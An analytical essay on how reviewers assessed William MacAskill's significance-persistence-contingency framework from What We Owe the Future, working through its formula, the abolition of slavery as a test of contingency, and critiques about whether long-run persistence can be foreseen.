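# How Reviewers of What We Owe the Future Judged Its Significance, Persistence and Contingency Framework

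## The framework and how it is calculated

*What We Owe the Future* (2022) is a book by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, a research field and social movement that looks for the best ways to help others. MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. He has very long timescales in mind, and the book is subtitled *A Million-Year View*. Plant's (2023) review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, lists the three premises of MacAskill's argument: future people count, there could be lots of them, and people alive today can make their lives go better.

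The third premise is partly a claim about history, so to defend it MacAskill needs a way to identify the events that shaped the long run. He proposes multiplying significance, persistence and contingency, a method called the SPC framework. In the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, he credits the idea to himself and Aron Vallinder, with further development by Teruji Thomas. The framework applies to a "state of affairs", meaning a lasting feature of the world that an event brings about, such as the absence of legal slavery.

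### Three factors and an extinct animal

MacAskill illustrates the framework with the glyptodont, a giant armoured relative of the armadillo. The last glyptodonts died about 12,000 years ago, and he attributes their extinction to human hunting. In this example, the hunting is the event and a world without glyptodonts is the state of affairs.

Significance is the average value that the state of affairs adds per unit of time. For the extinction of the glyptodonts, this is negative if the world is worse for the loss. To judge it, MacAskill would count the loss of the species in itself, the loss to people who could have eaten the meat or used the shells, and the effect on the ecosystems where the animals lived. Persistence is how long the state of affairs lasts. The extinction is very persistent, since the glyptodonts will presumably stay gone until the end of the universe. Contingency is the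 share of that time for which the state of affairs would not have existed without the event. *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent because nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill guesses that the extinction was not very contingent, because if one group of hunters had spared the last glyptodonts, a later group would probably have killed them.

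Even in this simple case the cause is disputed, since some scholars attribute the disappearance of the period's large animals mostly to natural causes, above all a changing climate. MacAskill replies in his notes that the vast majority of the genera lost in North America had already survived more than twelve similar glacial cycles, and that the extinctions fell heavily on big animals that were worth hunting. This is good evidence about what killed them, but fossils cannot show what would have happened without hunting, and a reader who still blamed the climate would put the contingency of the extinction on hunting close to zero.

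### The formula

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, a technical companion to the book, give exact definitions. Let V be the total value that a state of affairs contributes and T its duration, both on the assumption that the event occurs. Let ΔV and ΔT be the difference that the event makes to each, compared with the status quo. Then:

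- Sig = ΔV / ΔT
- Per = T
- Con = ΔT / T

Multiply the three, and ΔT and T cancel, which leaves ΔV, the value that the event added.

Their worked example has four periods, and the state of affairs is worth more in each than in the one before.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value contributed, if present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Present without the event? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Present with the event? | yes | yes | yes | yes |

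The event adds two periods, worth 1 and 8. Significance is therefore 9/2, persistence is 4, contingency is 1/2, and the product is 9. MacAskill and colleagues point out that adding 1 and 8 gives the same result. The significance of 4.5 is the average value of the extra periods only, whereas the average across all periods is 3 without the event and 3.75 with it. Significance in this version therefore already depends on the counterfactual, though a reader of the plain-language definitions might have expected only contingency to do so.

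The formula is an identity that holds for any numbers as long as ΔT is not zero, so no historical finding could refute it. Errors can come only from the inputs, so someone who rejects the answer in a particular case must reject one of them.

Multiplying persistence (T) by contingency (ΔT/T) gives ΔT, the added duration. Suppose that without the hunters who killed the last glyptodonts, other hunters would have done so 500 years later (an invented figure, not MacAskill's). The added duration is 500 years whether the universe has a billion years left or a trillion, because any increase in persistence lowers contingency in the same proportion. So however persistent an event's effect is, the event matters in the very long run only if that effect would otherwise have been missing for a very long time. Splitting the added duration into persistence and contingency helps only where those two are easier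 to estimate than the added duration itself.

The split also fails if the future is infinite. A delay of 500 years is a zero share of an endless future, and zero times infinity is undefined. In the notes to What We Owe the Future, MacAskill therefore advises assuming an end date for the universe, such as when the last black hole disappears from the part of it that humans can affect.

Dividing by ΔT causes a more practical difficulty. Suppose, in the four-period example, that an event doubles what periods 2 and 3 contribute but adds no period. The world gains 6, but contingency is 0 and significance is 6 divided by 0, which is undefined. The same problem affects what MacAskill calls trajectory changes. The review in City Journal describes his aim using a graph of the quality of human life over time. One can make the line longer, by helping humanity survive, or higher, by changing its trajectory.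 A trajectory change raises the line without lengthening it, so if the state of affairs under study is civilisation as a whole, the basic formula gives no answer. A narrower description, such as "civilisation with humane values", may make the calculation possible, since an event can prolong that state, but someone has to find the right description first.

MacAskill comes close to acknowledging the problem in a note to the book's appendix, where he suggests that the definitions should perhaps require the value of a state of affairs to depend only on how long it lasts. Taken strictly, this requirement would rule out the technical report's own example, in which two periods are worth 6 or 9 depending on which two they are.

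### The alternative definitions

MacAskill and colleagues also sketch a second set of definitions that avoids the division by zero. Significance becomes V/T, the average value per unit of time given the event. Persistence is still T. Contingency becomes ΔV/V, the share of the total value, rather than of the time, that is due to the event. For the four periods, the product is again 9 (15/4 × 4 × 9/15). For the event that doubled periods 2 and 3, it is 6 (6 × 2 × 1/2), where the first set gave no result.

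The drawback, the authors say, is that contingency is harder to estimate. The user must now work out how good the state of affairs would have been without the event, as well as how long it would have lasted. When the event is a small increase in something, such as a project's funding, contingency equals the proportional change in significance plus the proportional change in persistence, per unit of funding, and those two changes are sometimes easier to think about. The authors also suggest treating the probability that the state of affairs comes about at all as a fourth factor, which suits cases like the survival of civilisation beyond this millennium. They do not choose between the two sets of definitions, which agree when a state of affairs contributes a fixed amount per unit of time and the event does not change that amount.

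### Multiplying best guesses

So far every number has been known, but in practice, as MacAskill notes, one may be uncertain both about what an event leads to and about what would have happened without it. The authors assume that under uncertainty one should maximise expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Multiplying together a best guess at each factor, which is the obvious procedure, in general gives the wrong answer.

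An invented example, not from the technical report, shows how large the error can be. Suppose significance is certain to be 1 and there are two equally likely cases. In one, persistence is 10 and contingency is 1. In the other, persistence is 1,000 and contingency is 0.01. The gain is 10 in both cases, so the expected gain is 10. But average persistence is 505 and average contingency is 0.505, so multiplying the averages gives about 255.

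The averages don't show which persistence goes with which contingency. If the long-lasting case were instead the fully contingent one, the averages would be the same, but the true expected gain would be about 500. The first pairing is the one to worry about, since an arrangement that lasts for ages because it suits people is also one they might well have hit upon without the event.

MacAskill and colleagues warn against the mistake and define the factors to avoid it. Under uncertainty, significance is the change in expected value divided by the change in expected duration, persistence is the expected duration, and contingency is the change in expected duration divided by the expected duration. In the invented example, the product is 1 × 505 × 10/505, or 10, which is the correct answer. But contingency is now about 0.02, whereas averaging 1 and 0.01 gives about 0.5. A person asked for a best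 guess at each factor would not naturally supply the correct inputs.

MacAskill mentions the point in the notes to What We Owe The Future but says it will not be "hugely important" for the book's purposes. That may be fair for loose comparisons between events that differ in value by many orders of magnitude. It is harder to accept on the timescales in the book's subtitle. If the second case is changed to a persistence of a million and a contingency of 0.00001, the true expected gain is still 10, but the product of the averages is about 250,000. The error can itself be orders of magnitude in size, and it grows with the length of the future considered.

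A later model by MacAskill, from the research organisation Forethought, avoids this defect. It multiplies the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century by the expected value of the future *given* that humanity avoids that loss. The two factors can safely be multiplied because the second is conditional on the first.

### How reviewers restate it

Plant describes the formula correctly, as a multiplication, and explains contingency as whether, and for how long, the outcome would have occurred anyway. Other critics depart from it. According to Wolfendale, in *The Weight of Forever*, each factor "is weighted by expectation separately before they are summed together". This differs from the technical report twice over. Separate weighting is the procedure that its authors warn against, and they multiply the factors where Wolfendale has them adding. The second difference matters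 more. In a product, an outcome that would have happened anyway scores zero, however good and lasting it is. In a sum it would keep its full marks for being good and lasting, and the counterfactual would hardly matter. (A sum would also add years to value per year, which makes no sense as a quantity.)

The formula gives the value of one state of affairs at a time. Judging an event as a whole means adding up the results for the different features of the world that it affects. The total can serve as the "importance" term in a scheme that effective altruists already use to rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness.

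Wolfendale also explains contingency as roughly how rare a good is, or how unlikely it would be to occur if nobody chose to bring it about right now. This is close enough for a single rescue, but it is misleading for anything that was unlikely this year and nearly certain within a century, because a century's head start is a small share of a long duration. *The Problem with Longtermism* (Hyde, 2023) is more mistaken. It treats the framework as a simplified felicific calculus, the utilitarian method of scoring pleasures by their intensity, duration and so on, and matches contingency with that method's "certainty". Certainty concerns whether an outcome will follow if one acts, while contingency depends on what happens if one does not, so an event such as a sunrise can be certain without being contingent on anybody.

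An objection to adding up separately weighted factors does not apply to MacAskill's method. The reviewers' mistakes about the method do not, however, refute their other objections to longtermism.

### What would make it usable

MacAskill and his co-authors call thinking in terms of significance, persistence and contingency a "useful heuristic" for historical events and the long-run consequences of choices. They expect that some situations will call for a different framework, and they "make no claim to have the final word". They hope the framework will be useful to decision-makers and say that even rough estimates may be informative. MacAskill has since used much the same conditions in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he looks for effects that could easily not have occurred, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and *predictably* change the expected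 value of the future.

"Predictably" is the hard part. The formula cannot be false, so the fair way to judge it is by its use. The three tests are whether anyone can estimate the inputs for a past event, such as the abolition of slavery, or for a future one; whether informed people who tried would roughly agree on the numbers; and whether the result would give someone reason to act differently. The framework could pass one of these tests and fail another. Historians might agree that an event was contingent but have no idea whether its effects will last another thousand years, and a very rough estimate might be enough to choose between two projects if one is plainly thousands of times better.

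## Whether contingency can be estimated, and the case of abolition

Estimating an event's contingency means estimating how history would have gone without it. MacAskill's longest attempt is a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* on the abolition of slavery. He argues that abolition was not inevitable, and that widespread, legal slavery could still exist today had history gone differently.

### MacAskill's evidence

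The main rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up its slave system because it no longer paid. If he was right, the campaigners made little difference because slavery was already in decline. MacAskill sides with Seymour Drescher and most later historians, who think slavery was still very profitable. British colonies were producing more sugar than the rest of the world combined, and ending slavery raised the shelf price of sugar in Britain by about half. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending, and the government did not finish repaying the loan that funded it until 2015. Britain had abolished its slave trade in 1807, and enforcing the ban cost it almost 2 per cent of national income a year until 1867.

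These sums are good evidence that Britain did not abolish slavery to save money, but much weaker evidence that abolition was contingent. A Parliament that will spend 40 per cent of a year's budget on a moral cause probably answers to a public that already cares about it, and the more widespread that concern was, the less it may have depended on a few people. MacAskill still has to show that the concern might never have arisen.

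MacAskill asks whether abolition was more like electricity, which was more or less inevitable once somebody had the idea, or more like the necktie, which became nearly universal but could easily not have. He admits that this is hard to tell, because abolition happened only once, in a single wave, and nobody can rerun history.

Since history cannot be rerun, the closest substitute is to compare countries. MacAskill says that if liberal thinkers in several places had arrived at abolitionism independently, this would strongly support the historian David Eltis's view that the general trend of liberal thought made abolition very likely. French writers did denounce slavery, and France made a half-hearted attempt to abolish it in 1794. But a visit to London inspired the founder of the French abolitionist society, and Napoleon repealed the law after eight years. MacAskill adds that liberal societies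 can tolerate practices that conflict with their principles for a long time. For example, the United States conscripted men for the Vietnam War, and until the 1970s a state prison farm in Mississippi worked its convicts much as plantations had worked slaves. He also does not think mechanization would have ended slavery. Mechanical harvesting spread through the American South only after the Second World War, and many enslaved people were domestic servants or sex slaves, whose work machines would not have replaced.

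MacAskill thinks the activism of a fairly small group of Quakers, a pacifist Christian denomination, partly explains abolition. The one he admires most is Benjamin Lay (1682–1759), a dwarf who saw slavery at first hand in Barbados and then used guerrilla theatre to shame slave-owning Quakers. MacAskill asks readers to be open to the idea that abolition depended on this particular campaign, but he also sees merit in the view that liberalism had already made it very likely.

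### Sooner, or at all?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts this evidence as ample proof that abolitionists made slavery end sooner, but he is unsure whether widespread race-based slavery would have survived until 1950, or until today, without them. If the Quakers and the British campaigners had faltered, the same social movement might have produced other activists to take up the cause. Alexander does not mention the SPC framework here, but his doubt concerns the contingency of abolition, not its significance or persistence.

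Plant does apply the three criteria by name. He finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have happened and puts contingency in such cases "on the order of decades", then allows 300 years for the sake of argument. He says that hastening abolition by that much would be a magnificent achievement, but a disappointing one for a book about the next million years. The review in Asterisk allows for the possibility of a delay of decades or even centuries. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2022) calls the evidence about what would have happened without the Quakers "fairly weak". Following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, it traces most of the pressure for abolition to cultural changes centuries earlier that attracted Protestants to universal rules. On that view, the Quakers probably affected when abolition happened, but other people brought up on the same rules could have achieved it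 later.

Estimates of contingency depend heavily on whether campaigners made abolition happen sooner or made it happen at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that freedom from slavery lasts a million years and would have begun 100 years later without the campaigners. They added 100 years out of a million, so contingency is 0.0001. If there was also a 1 per cent chance that slavery would have been permanent without them, the expected added time is 99 per cent of 100 years plus 1 per cent of a million years, or 10,099 years, about a hundred times as much.

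| Delay, if slavery would have ended anyway | Chance that it would never have ended | Expected years added | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 300 years | 0 | 300 | 0.0003 |
| 100 years | 1% | 10,099 | 0.0101 |
| 300 years | 1% | 10,297 | 0.0103 |
| 100 years | 10% | 100,090 | 0.1001 |

If permanent slavery had a 1 per cent chance, it would hardly matter whether the delay would otherwise have been 100 years or Plant's 300. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance doubles the original estimate of 100 years. Historians can usefully argue about whether slavery would have lasted decades or centuries more, but the estimate depends almost entirely on a probability that they cannot get from historical records.

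MacAskill could reply that the framework deals in expected value, so he needs only a small chance that slavery would have been permanent. But permanence is a very demanding condition. If each century without the campaigners had brought only a 1 per cent chance of abolition, slavery would have lasted another 10,000 years on average. That is enough for a contingency of about 0.01, but the chance of slavery surviving for a million years would have been practically nil. For slavery to be permanent, something must bring the chance of abolition down to zero and keep it there. MacAskill suggests that a future lock-in of values, perhaps through artificial intelligence, could do this. If lock-in arrived while slavery was still legal, a delay of a century or two could become permanent. The contingency of what the Quakers did in the eighteenth century therefore depends partly on a forecast about technology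 that does not yet exist.

Contingency is easier to estimate where there is a trend to extend. MacAskill also credits German environmentalists with enabling the solar industry to grow until it was competitive. Bayesian Investor compared this with Swanson's law, the regular fall in the price of solar panels as production grows. Progress had been fairly steady before the German Greens acted, and there seemed to be enough demand elsewhere to keep it going, so the reviewer guessed that Germany had brought solar power forward by a year or two. Anyone who disputes that guess can at least use the price trend to do so. There is no comparable trend for movements to abolish slavery everywhere, because none existed before the eighteenth century.

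### What Brown claims

MacAskill relies most on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown of Columbia University, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) describes the British antislavery movement as a historical accident that might easily never have occurred. After MacAskill's book came out, Brown discussed the question at length with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from the effective altruism movement. He said the subject by its nature "can't be proved or disproved", but he thinks the changes that led to abolition were very unlikely given the state of the world in the eighteenth century. Slavery had been normal throughout recorded history, and philosophers and lawyers had called it contrary to nature for centuries without starting a movement against it. He also knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave it up because it was no longer profitable. He sees no reason why slavery could not have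 lasted into the early twentieth century without abolition.

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown says that slavery could have lasted "well into the 20th century" and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force. But he also says that he is not calling abolition "unlikely or highly contingent", and that there is no way to know how things would have played out otherwise.

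Brown's two interviews seem to conflict, but he may have been talking about different things. He told 80,000 Hours that the most unlikely step was for a movement against slavery to begin at all, and that legislation became far more likely once one existed. In the magazine he was discussing abolition across the Americas and today's worldwide consensus, which could have been likely once a movement had begun, even if its beginning was unlikely.

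A historian who calls abolition contingent usually means that it might easily not have happened when and how it did, but in the SPC framework, contingency measures how much of the following million years would have been different. Taken as an estimate, slavery lasting "well into the 20th century" is a delay of a century or so, which again gives a contingency of 0.0001. Brown did not offer it as an estimate and sets no upper limit on the delay, but MacAskill cannot get a high contingency out of Brown's work without adding a probability of his own.

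Informed people seem to differ so much about the likely delay because they have different comparisons in mind. Plant thinks of the movements for women's rights, LGBT rights and animal rights, in which lots of people had the same ideas at around the same time. He asks whether nobody would have thought of animal liberation if Peter Singer had not published *Animal Liberation* in 1975. His comparison suggests a delay of decades at most. Brown thinks of the thousands of years in which slavery had critics and rebels but no movement to end it everywhere, which suggests a very long delay.

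Plant's movements all reached their height after abolitionism, however, and may owe something to it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Brown says that the campaign for women's rights came directly out of the campaign against slavery, and that the American civil rights movement later helped make the gay rights movement possible. If so, these movements are poor evidence of what would have happened without abolitionists. But the long record of slavery is an imperfect guide too, since the 1780s differed from most of history in ways that would have remained even if one campaign had failed. Brown himself doubts that anyone could have gone back, after the American Revolution, to treating slavery as a fact of the world for which nobody was responsible. He agrees that the widening of the franchise, a trend that did not depend on the Quakers, helped to undermine slavery in Western Europe. A replacement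 after a century or two seems more plausible to me than either extreme, but that depends on which comparison to trust, and the evidence does not settle this.

### The moment and the campaigners

Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, says that Brown emphasises the contingency of the historical moment, while MacAskill emphasises the contingency of the activists' choices. For Brown, the moment was the quarrel that became the American Revolution. When colonists appealed to their natural rights against Parliament, British writers called them hypocrites for owning slaves, and the colonists blamed British ships for bringing the slaves. Neither side was proposing to free anybody, but the argument made slavery something people could be blamed for, and so made opposing it a mark of virtue.

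The framework needs the contingency of choices, because MacAskill wants to know what people can achieve by deciding to act. If the American Revolution made the difference, the contingency score belongs to the Revolution, which nobody fought in order to end the British slave trade. Valuing the abolitionist campaign therefore means imagining Britain in 1783, just after it lost its American colonies, without the activists, and estimating how long it would have been before others did the same work.

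The rarity of the moment does not settle that question, because a rare moment might last long enough for other leaders to come forward or pass before they did. Brown says that the British elite's reflection on what had gone wrong in America was profound but lasted only a couple of years, which suggests that the activists were important. But he also sees possible substitutes for them. Some evangelical Christians turned against slavery because planters would not let slaves hear the gospel, and he thinks this might have become another route to abolition if there had been no Quakers. He considers Thomas Clarkson, who devoted himself to a national campaign against the slave trade, the most important person in the English movement. Yet he says that Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six.

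Historians disagree about the later stages as well. Brown stresses that Britain had an antislavery lobby for nearly fifty years, waiting for favorable political conditions. That makes any single success, such as the emancipation act of 1833, look less contingent, because the lobby would have tried again if it had failed. Michael Taylor, whom MacAskill also cites, thinks the act could have taken decades longer. Two of the leading campaigners, William Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, died between 1833 and 1838, and Taylor suggests that without success by then, emancipation could have stalled altogether.

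Contingency scores are also harder to interpret if several events were all necessary. Suppose slavery would never have ended if any one of the Revolution, the Quakers or Clarkson had been missing. Each then has a contingency of 1, and the formula assigns each the whole value of abolition. These results are consistent because each calculation removes a different event, but the scores can't be added together or read as shares of the credit. This dependence on other events also matters to anyone who hopes to imitate Benjamin Lay, because a campaign like his achieves nothing if the other necessary events don't happen.

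### Whig history

Whig history is history written as progress towards the present, with the past judged by present values. Herbert Butterfield, the Cambridge historian who made the term famous in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), complained of historians who praise revolutions provided they succeeded and who end up endorsing the present.

The habit can bias an estimate of contingency in either direction. A historian who thinks history was always heading towards the present will see abolition as inevitable and underestimate its contingency. One who sees progress as the work of heroes who recognised the truth early will overestimate it, by giving them credit for everything that followed.

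British writing about abolition long treated the abolitionists as heroes. Wyman-McCarthy quotes the Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky, who counted England's crusade against slavery among the very few perfectly virtuous episodes in the history of nations. Wyman-McCarthy thinks MacAskill shares the essence of this view, if not its triumphalism. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he began his research determined not to tell that story, which he found complacent, and only slowly came to think that particular individuals had mattered. This makes him a more persuasive witness to their importance than someone who set out to admire them.

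Two pieces of criticism come close to accusing MacAskill of Whig history, though neither uses the term. *What We Owe the Past*, by James Kent and Michael Lazarus in Logos, objects to what it calls the "nineteenth century story of the history of progress" and finds his theory of moral change highly deterministic. This misdescribes the abolition chapter, which argues at length against inevitability. Kent and Lazarus even quote, in a note, his statement that there is no inevitable arc of progress. Hyde is more accurate in saying that longtermism has to assume that history is *not* deterministic.

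Their complaint about heroes is better. They say that MacAskill rejects economic explanations in order to give more power to the individual who can shift moral values, and they point out that he leaves out Lay's hostility to marketplace values, which is central to the biography he relies on. They also object that he cites the historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn called his own findings consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. That need not be a mistake, because Williams argued both that slavery helped to finance British industry and that industrial capitalism then destroyed slavery. A historian can accept the first claim without the second, and only the second affects contingency.

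Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, focuses on who is missing from MacAskill's account of abolition. MacAskill does not mention Abraham Lincoln, or Toussaint Louverture and Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the Haitian Revolution. He refers to that revolution without explaining it, and Schliesser cannot recall any mention of the American Civil War. Schliesser says that in MacAskill's narrative moral change ended slavery, "not revolution, war, or the buying off of ...". This is a little unfair, because MacAskill gives the cost of buying off the slave owners and says that a rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped convince members of Parliament. MacAskill also warns readers that he is looking at "just one part of this narrative". He focuses on the parts that are unexpected or hard to explain, and he quotes Brown's remark that the causes of slave resistance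 are not particularly mysterious.

That is a bad way to estimate contingency, though a reasonable way to choose a story. Working out what would have happened without the Quakers means considering everything else that might have ended slavery, and the causes that are easiest to explain are the ones most likely to have operated anyway. Enslaved people, for example, would have gone on rebelling if Lay had never been born. Leaving out most of these causes makes the campaigners look harder to replace than they were.

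It is difficult to say how much harder. Enslaved people had resisted for thousands of years before the revolution that began in Haiti in 1791 became the first revolt with lasting success, so rebellion alone might have been a very slow route to worldwide abolition. The American Civil War was not an independent route either, since it grew out of a conflict over slavery that abolitionists had helped to create. But the rebels in Haiti overthrew the wealthiest slave colony in the Americas decades before Parliament freed anyone in the Caribbean. A serious estimate of what the Quakers contributed would have to include a guess at how many more such revolutions would have happened by 1950 without them.

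## Whether persistence can be foreseen

The hunters who killed the last glyptodonts changed the world for at least 12,000 years without knowing it. To judge a past event, it is enough to know that its effect lasted, but someone deciding what to do now also has to predict which actions will have lasting effects and whether those effects will be good or bad. MacAskill's historical examples mostly support the claim that some effects last, while his critics mostly doubt that anyone can identify those effects in advance.

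### Early plasticity, later rigidity

MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. His main example is China. Confucianism was one of several philosophies competing for influence during the Hundred Schools of Thought period, but by the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, Chinese philosophical culture had become much harder to change. Alexander illustrates the same pattern with the US Constitution. A slightly better speech at the Constitutional Convention might have got rid of the Senate, but almost nobody seriously expects to change the Constitution that much today.

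MacAskill calls this "early plasticity, later rigidity". He thinks the whole world is now where China was during the Hundred Schools, with rival moral outlooks and none dominant. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and perform the same tasks as people at least as well as they can, could end that period. Writing let ideas influence society for thousands of years, and he thinks AI could let them do so for millions, because an AI need not die. The values that happened to be dominant when AGI arrived might then stay dominant, which he calls lock-in.

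There is also some statistical evidence that effects can last. Before the book came out, the Forethought Foundation paid for a check of seven econometric papers that MacAskill was considering citing. They link, for example, Africa's slave trades to mistrust today, and medieval persecution of Jews to violence against them under the Nazis. Sevilla (2021), in *Persistence*, found moderate evidence that events affect people's descendants several generations later. A difference of one standard deviation in the earlier event was associated with a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in the later outcome, but only about 0.11 in the studies that tried to isolate causes. Sevilla left open whether such effects usually fade, stay constant or grow, which is the most important question for extrapolating to a million years. The sample is probably biased towards persistence, since researchers tend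 to study events they already suspect had lasting effects.

### Why a long record proves little

If each year there is a constant chance r that something undoes a change, the change lasts 1/r years on average. The rates in this table are invented.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Average duration | Survives 200 years | Survives 2,000 years | Survives a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 82% | 14% | practically never |
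| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 98% | 82% | practically never |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 years | 99.98% | 99.8% | 37% |

The US Constitution has lasted for more than 200 years. Surviving that long is almost equally likely whether the yearly chance of ending is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, so it hardly helps to distinguish the two rates, even though the average duration is a hundred times longer at the lower one. The 2,000 years of Confucian influence are more informative. They count heavily against an average duration of 1,000 years, but they are only about 1.2 times as likely if the average is a million years as if it is 10,000.

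MacAskill's account of plasticity and rigidity contradicts the assumption of a constant rate. If values set like glass, the chance of reversal falls over time. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 a year for a century and then drops to zero. The change has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever, but during that century nobody could distinguish it from a change that faces the same yearly risk indefinitely and lasts 1,000 years on average. Very long persistence depends on the drop in risk, and past survival is poor evidence that the drop will happen.

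Extinction is the clearest case of a change with almost no chance of reversal, and Hyde counts it among MacAskill's better examples. He is much more doubtful about everything else. He asks whether anyone can see the influence of our ancestors of forty thousand years ago, and thinks it unlikely that they define our civilisation. He also points out that people adapt to change, and that if the sea rises they will build dikes, as the Dutch have. A physical change can therefore persist while its effect on people's lives shrinks, which in the SPC framework is a loss of significance rather than of persistence.

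In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) works out how such rates affect the value of long-term projects. The paper is not a review of MacAskill's book, but it deals with the same difficulty. Tarsney calls a state of the world persistent if the world is unlikely to leave it in any given period. He adds a condition called "complement persistence", which requires that the world without the change also tend to stay as it is. A project stops making a difference if a later event destroys what it achieved or would have brought about the same result without it. The possibility of such events acts like a discount rate on the project's value.

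If the yearly chance of losing a good state is a constant r, and the yearly chance of reaching it by another route is a constant q, a project that brings it about adds an average of 1/(r + q) years in that state. If r is 1 in a million and q is 1 in 100, the project adds about 100 years. A forecast that ignored q would put the figure at a million years, ten thousand times too high. Complement persistence, meaning how long the world would otherwise go without the good state, therefore covers much of what MacAskill treats as contingency.

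Tarsney also separates two complaints that critics of longtermism often treat as one. The first is that nothing people can do would have large and lasting effects. The second, which he finds much more plausible, is that such actions exist but people cannot identify them. He suggests that someone who knew the true odds of every outcome could write instructions for the world's key people and institutions, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to make them pay attention. But ordinary people may not know which institutions are about to become rigid, or exactly how to protect a good one.

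Some persistence is easy to foresee but unimportant. For example, a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground will probably still be there in a million years. For things that do matter, Tarsney notes that the accuracy of expert political forecasts falls towards chance within about five years, though it remains better than chance, and he knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. He concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if one simply maximises expected value and accepts tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of the facts, however, the case depends heavily on those tiny probabilities.

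### Founders and what became of their plans

Alexander argues that Mohammed, Washington and Confucius couldn't really foresee how their influence would develop, and might not be happy with the civilisations they created. Mohammed's influence has certainly lasted, since Muslims still follow his rule against eating pork, but Alexander wants an example of people who aimed at a particular improvement, achieved it and made it permanent. MacAskill offers abolition, but Alexander doubts this example because of questions about its contingency.

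Alexander adds a good argument for acting early. Slavery came to America gradually, and he thinks a few court cases in the 1600s might have stopped it or made it much less severe. Winning those cases would have been far easier than fighting a civil war two centuries later. But the argument helps only people who can tell which of today's minor disputes resemble those cases. Alexander suggests opposing octopus farming while the industry is too small to put up much resistance, though he admits he does not know how to find a cause on the scale of abolition.

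An organisation that lasts may stop doing what its founders wanted. *Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob, 2022) takes the example of Scotscare, a charity for Scots in London, from MacAskill's book. When the charity began, Scots in London were poor and faced discrimination. This is no longer true, and the founders would presumably want the charity to change its strategy, but it still supports Scots in London. Scoring its persistence by its age would give a high number even though the charity has lost most of its purpose.

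Kelsey Piper generalizes from such cases in her Asterisk review. She objects that MacAskill shows that people have sometimes changed the distant future but doesn't estimate how often they succeed when they try. She asks what share of those who tried failed, and how many founded institutions that outlived them but took on unrelated values. She doesn't deny that abolition was a triumph, but she finds it hard to count as a longtermist achievement because, she says, the benefits to enslaved people, their children and their grandchildren mostly justify it without any appeal to the distant future.

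She is more generous about the founding of the United States, going further than MacAskill by calling it one of the biggest longtermist success stories in history. But she asks how many governments with similar aims failed, including those in France around the same time, how good America would look to its founders today, and what use the example is to people who aren't starting a revolution. The question about failures is the most damaging to an estimate of persistence. If only one of a hundred constitutions with similar hopes lasted, we could infer very little from its survival about the next one's prospects.

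Contingency does not fill this gap. Reich and Manuali point out in *The Long, Long, Long Run* that if history could easily have gone differently, people may be able to steer it, but it may also be random. Hyde comes close to the same problem when he says that MacAskill is committed to history being extremely sensitive to small causes, because MacAskill thinks a tiny change of timing would have led to different people being born. Hyde doubts that history is so fragile. If it is, MacAskill has a problem, since almost every action would be highly contingent and almost none would have foreseeable results.

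Within the SPC framework, randomness reduces expected significance. An action that is equally likely to make the future better or worse by the same amount has an expected value of zero, however long the effect lasts. If the action will change the future by 100 units in one direction or the other, and the odds are 51 to 49 that the change is good, its expected value is 2 units. Even that small fraction of the possible change matters a lot if the change affects everyone yet to be born. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can justify even a 51 per cent estimate that an action's long-term effect will be good.

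### The washout argument

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, says that nobody can foresee persistence. He does not discuss the SPC framework, but his three versions of the argument apply to different parts of it.

One version relies on physics. Each movement of a hand disturbs particles, which disturb others, and standard cosmology sets no end to time. In an infinite future, particles will by chance form every possible arrangement, including suffering brains and wonderful worlds, and the movement will affect which ones appear where. So every action has infinitely many good and bad effects, and its expected value is undefined. Schwitzgebel offers this partly as an absurdity, to show that people should care more about the near future than the far. MacAskill advises assuming an end date for the universe, but this blocks the argument only for someone who is certain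 of the date, because even a 0.1 per cent chance of infinite effects leaves the expected value undefined.

In another version of the argument, the future is finite but nobody knows what would be good for it. Schwitzgebel does not think we can justifiably be even 60 per cent confident that peace in 2023 is better than nuclear war for the rest of the planet's history. A war that killed almost everyone might teach the survivors to be careful with technology. Human extinction might make room for a less technological and longer-lasting species, perhaps descended from dolphins. He doesn't endorse these arguments, but he finds them about as plausible as longtermists' forecasts.

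Schwitzgebel's argument is too sceptical as it stands. Inventing a story in which war turns out well does not show that such stories are as likely as ones in which it turns out badly. A commenter on his post replied that survival gives people more time to work out what is best to do. Schwitzgebel answered that the extra time might cost a better species its chance to exist. That is possible, but he would need to show that it is about as likely as the alternative, and he gives no way to estimate its likelihood.

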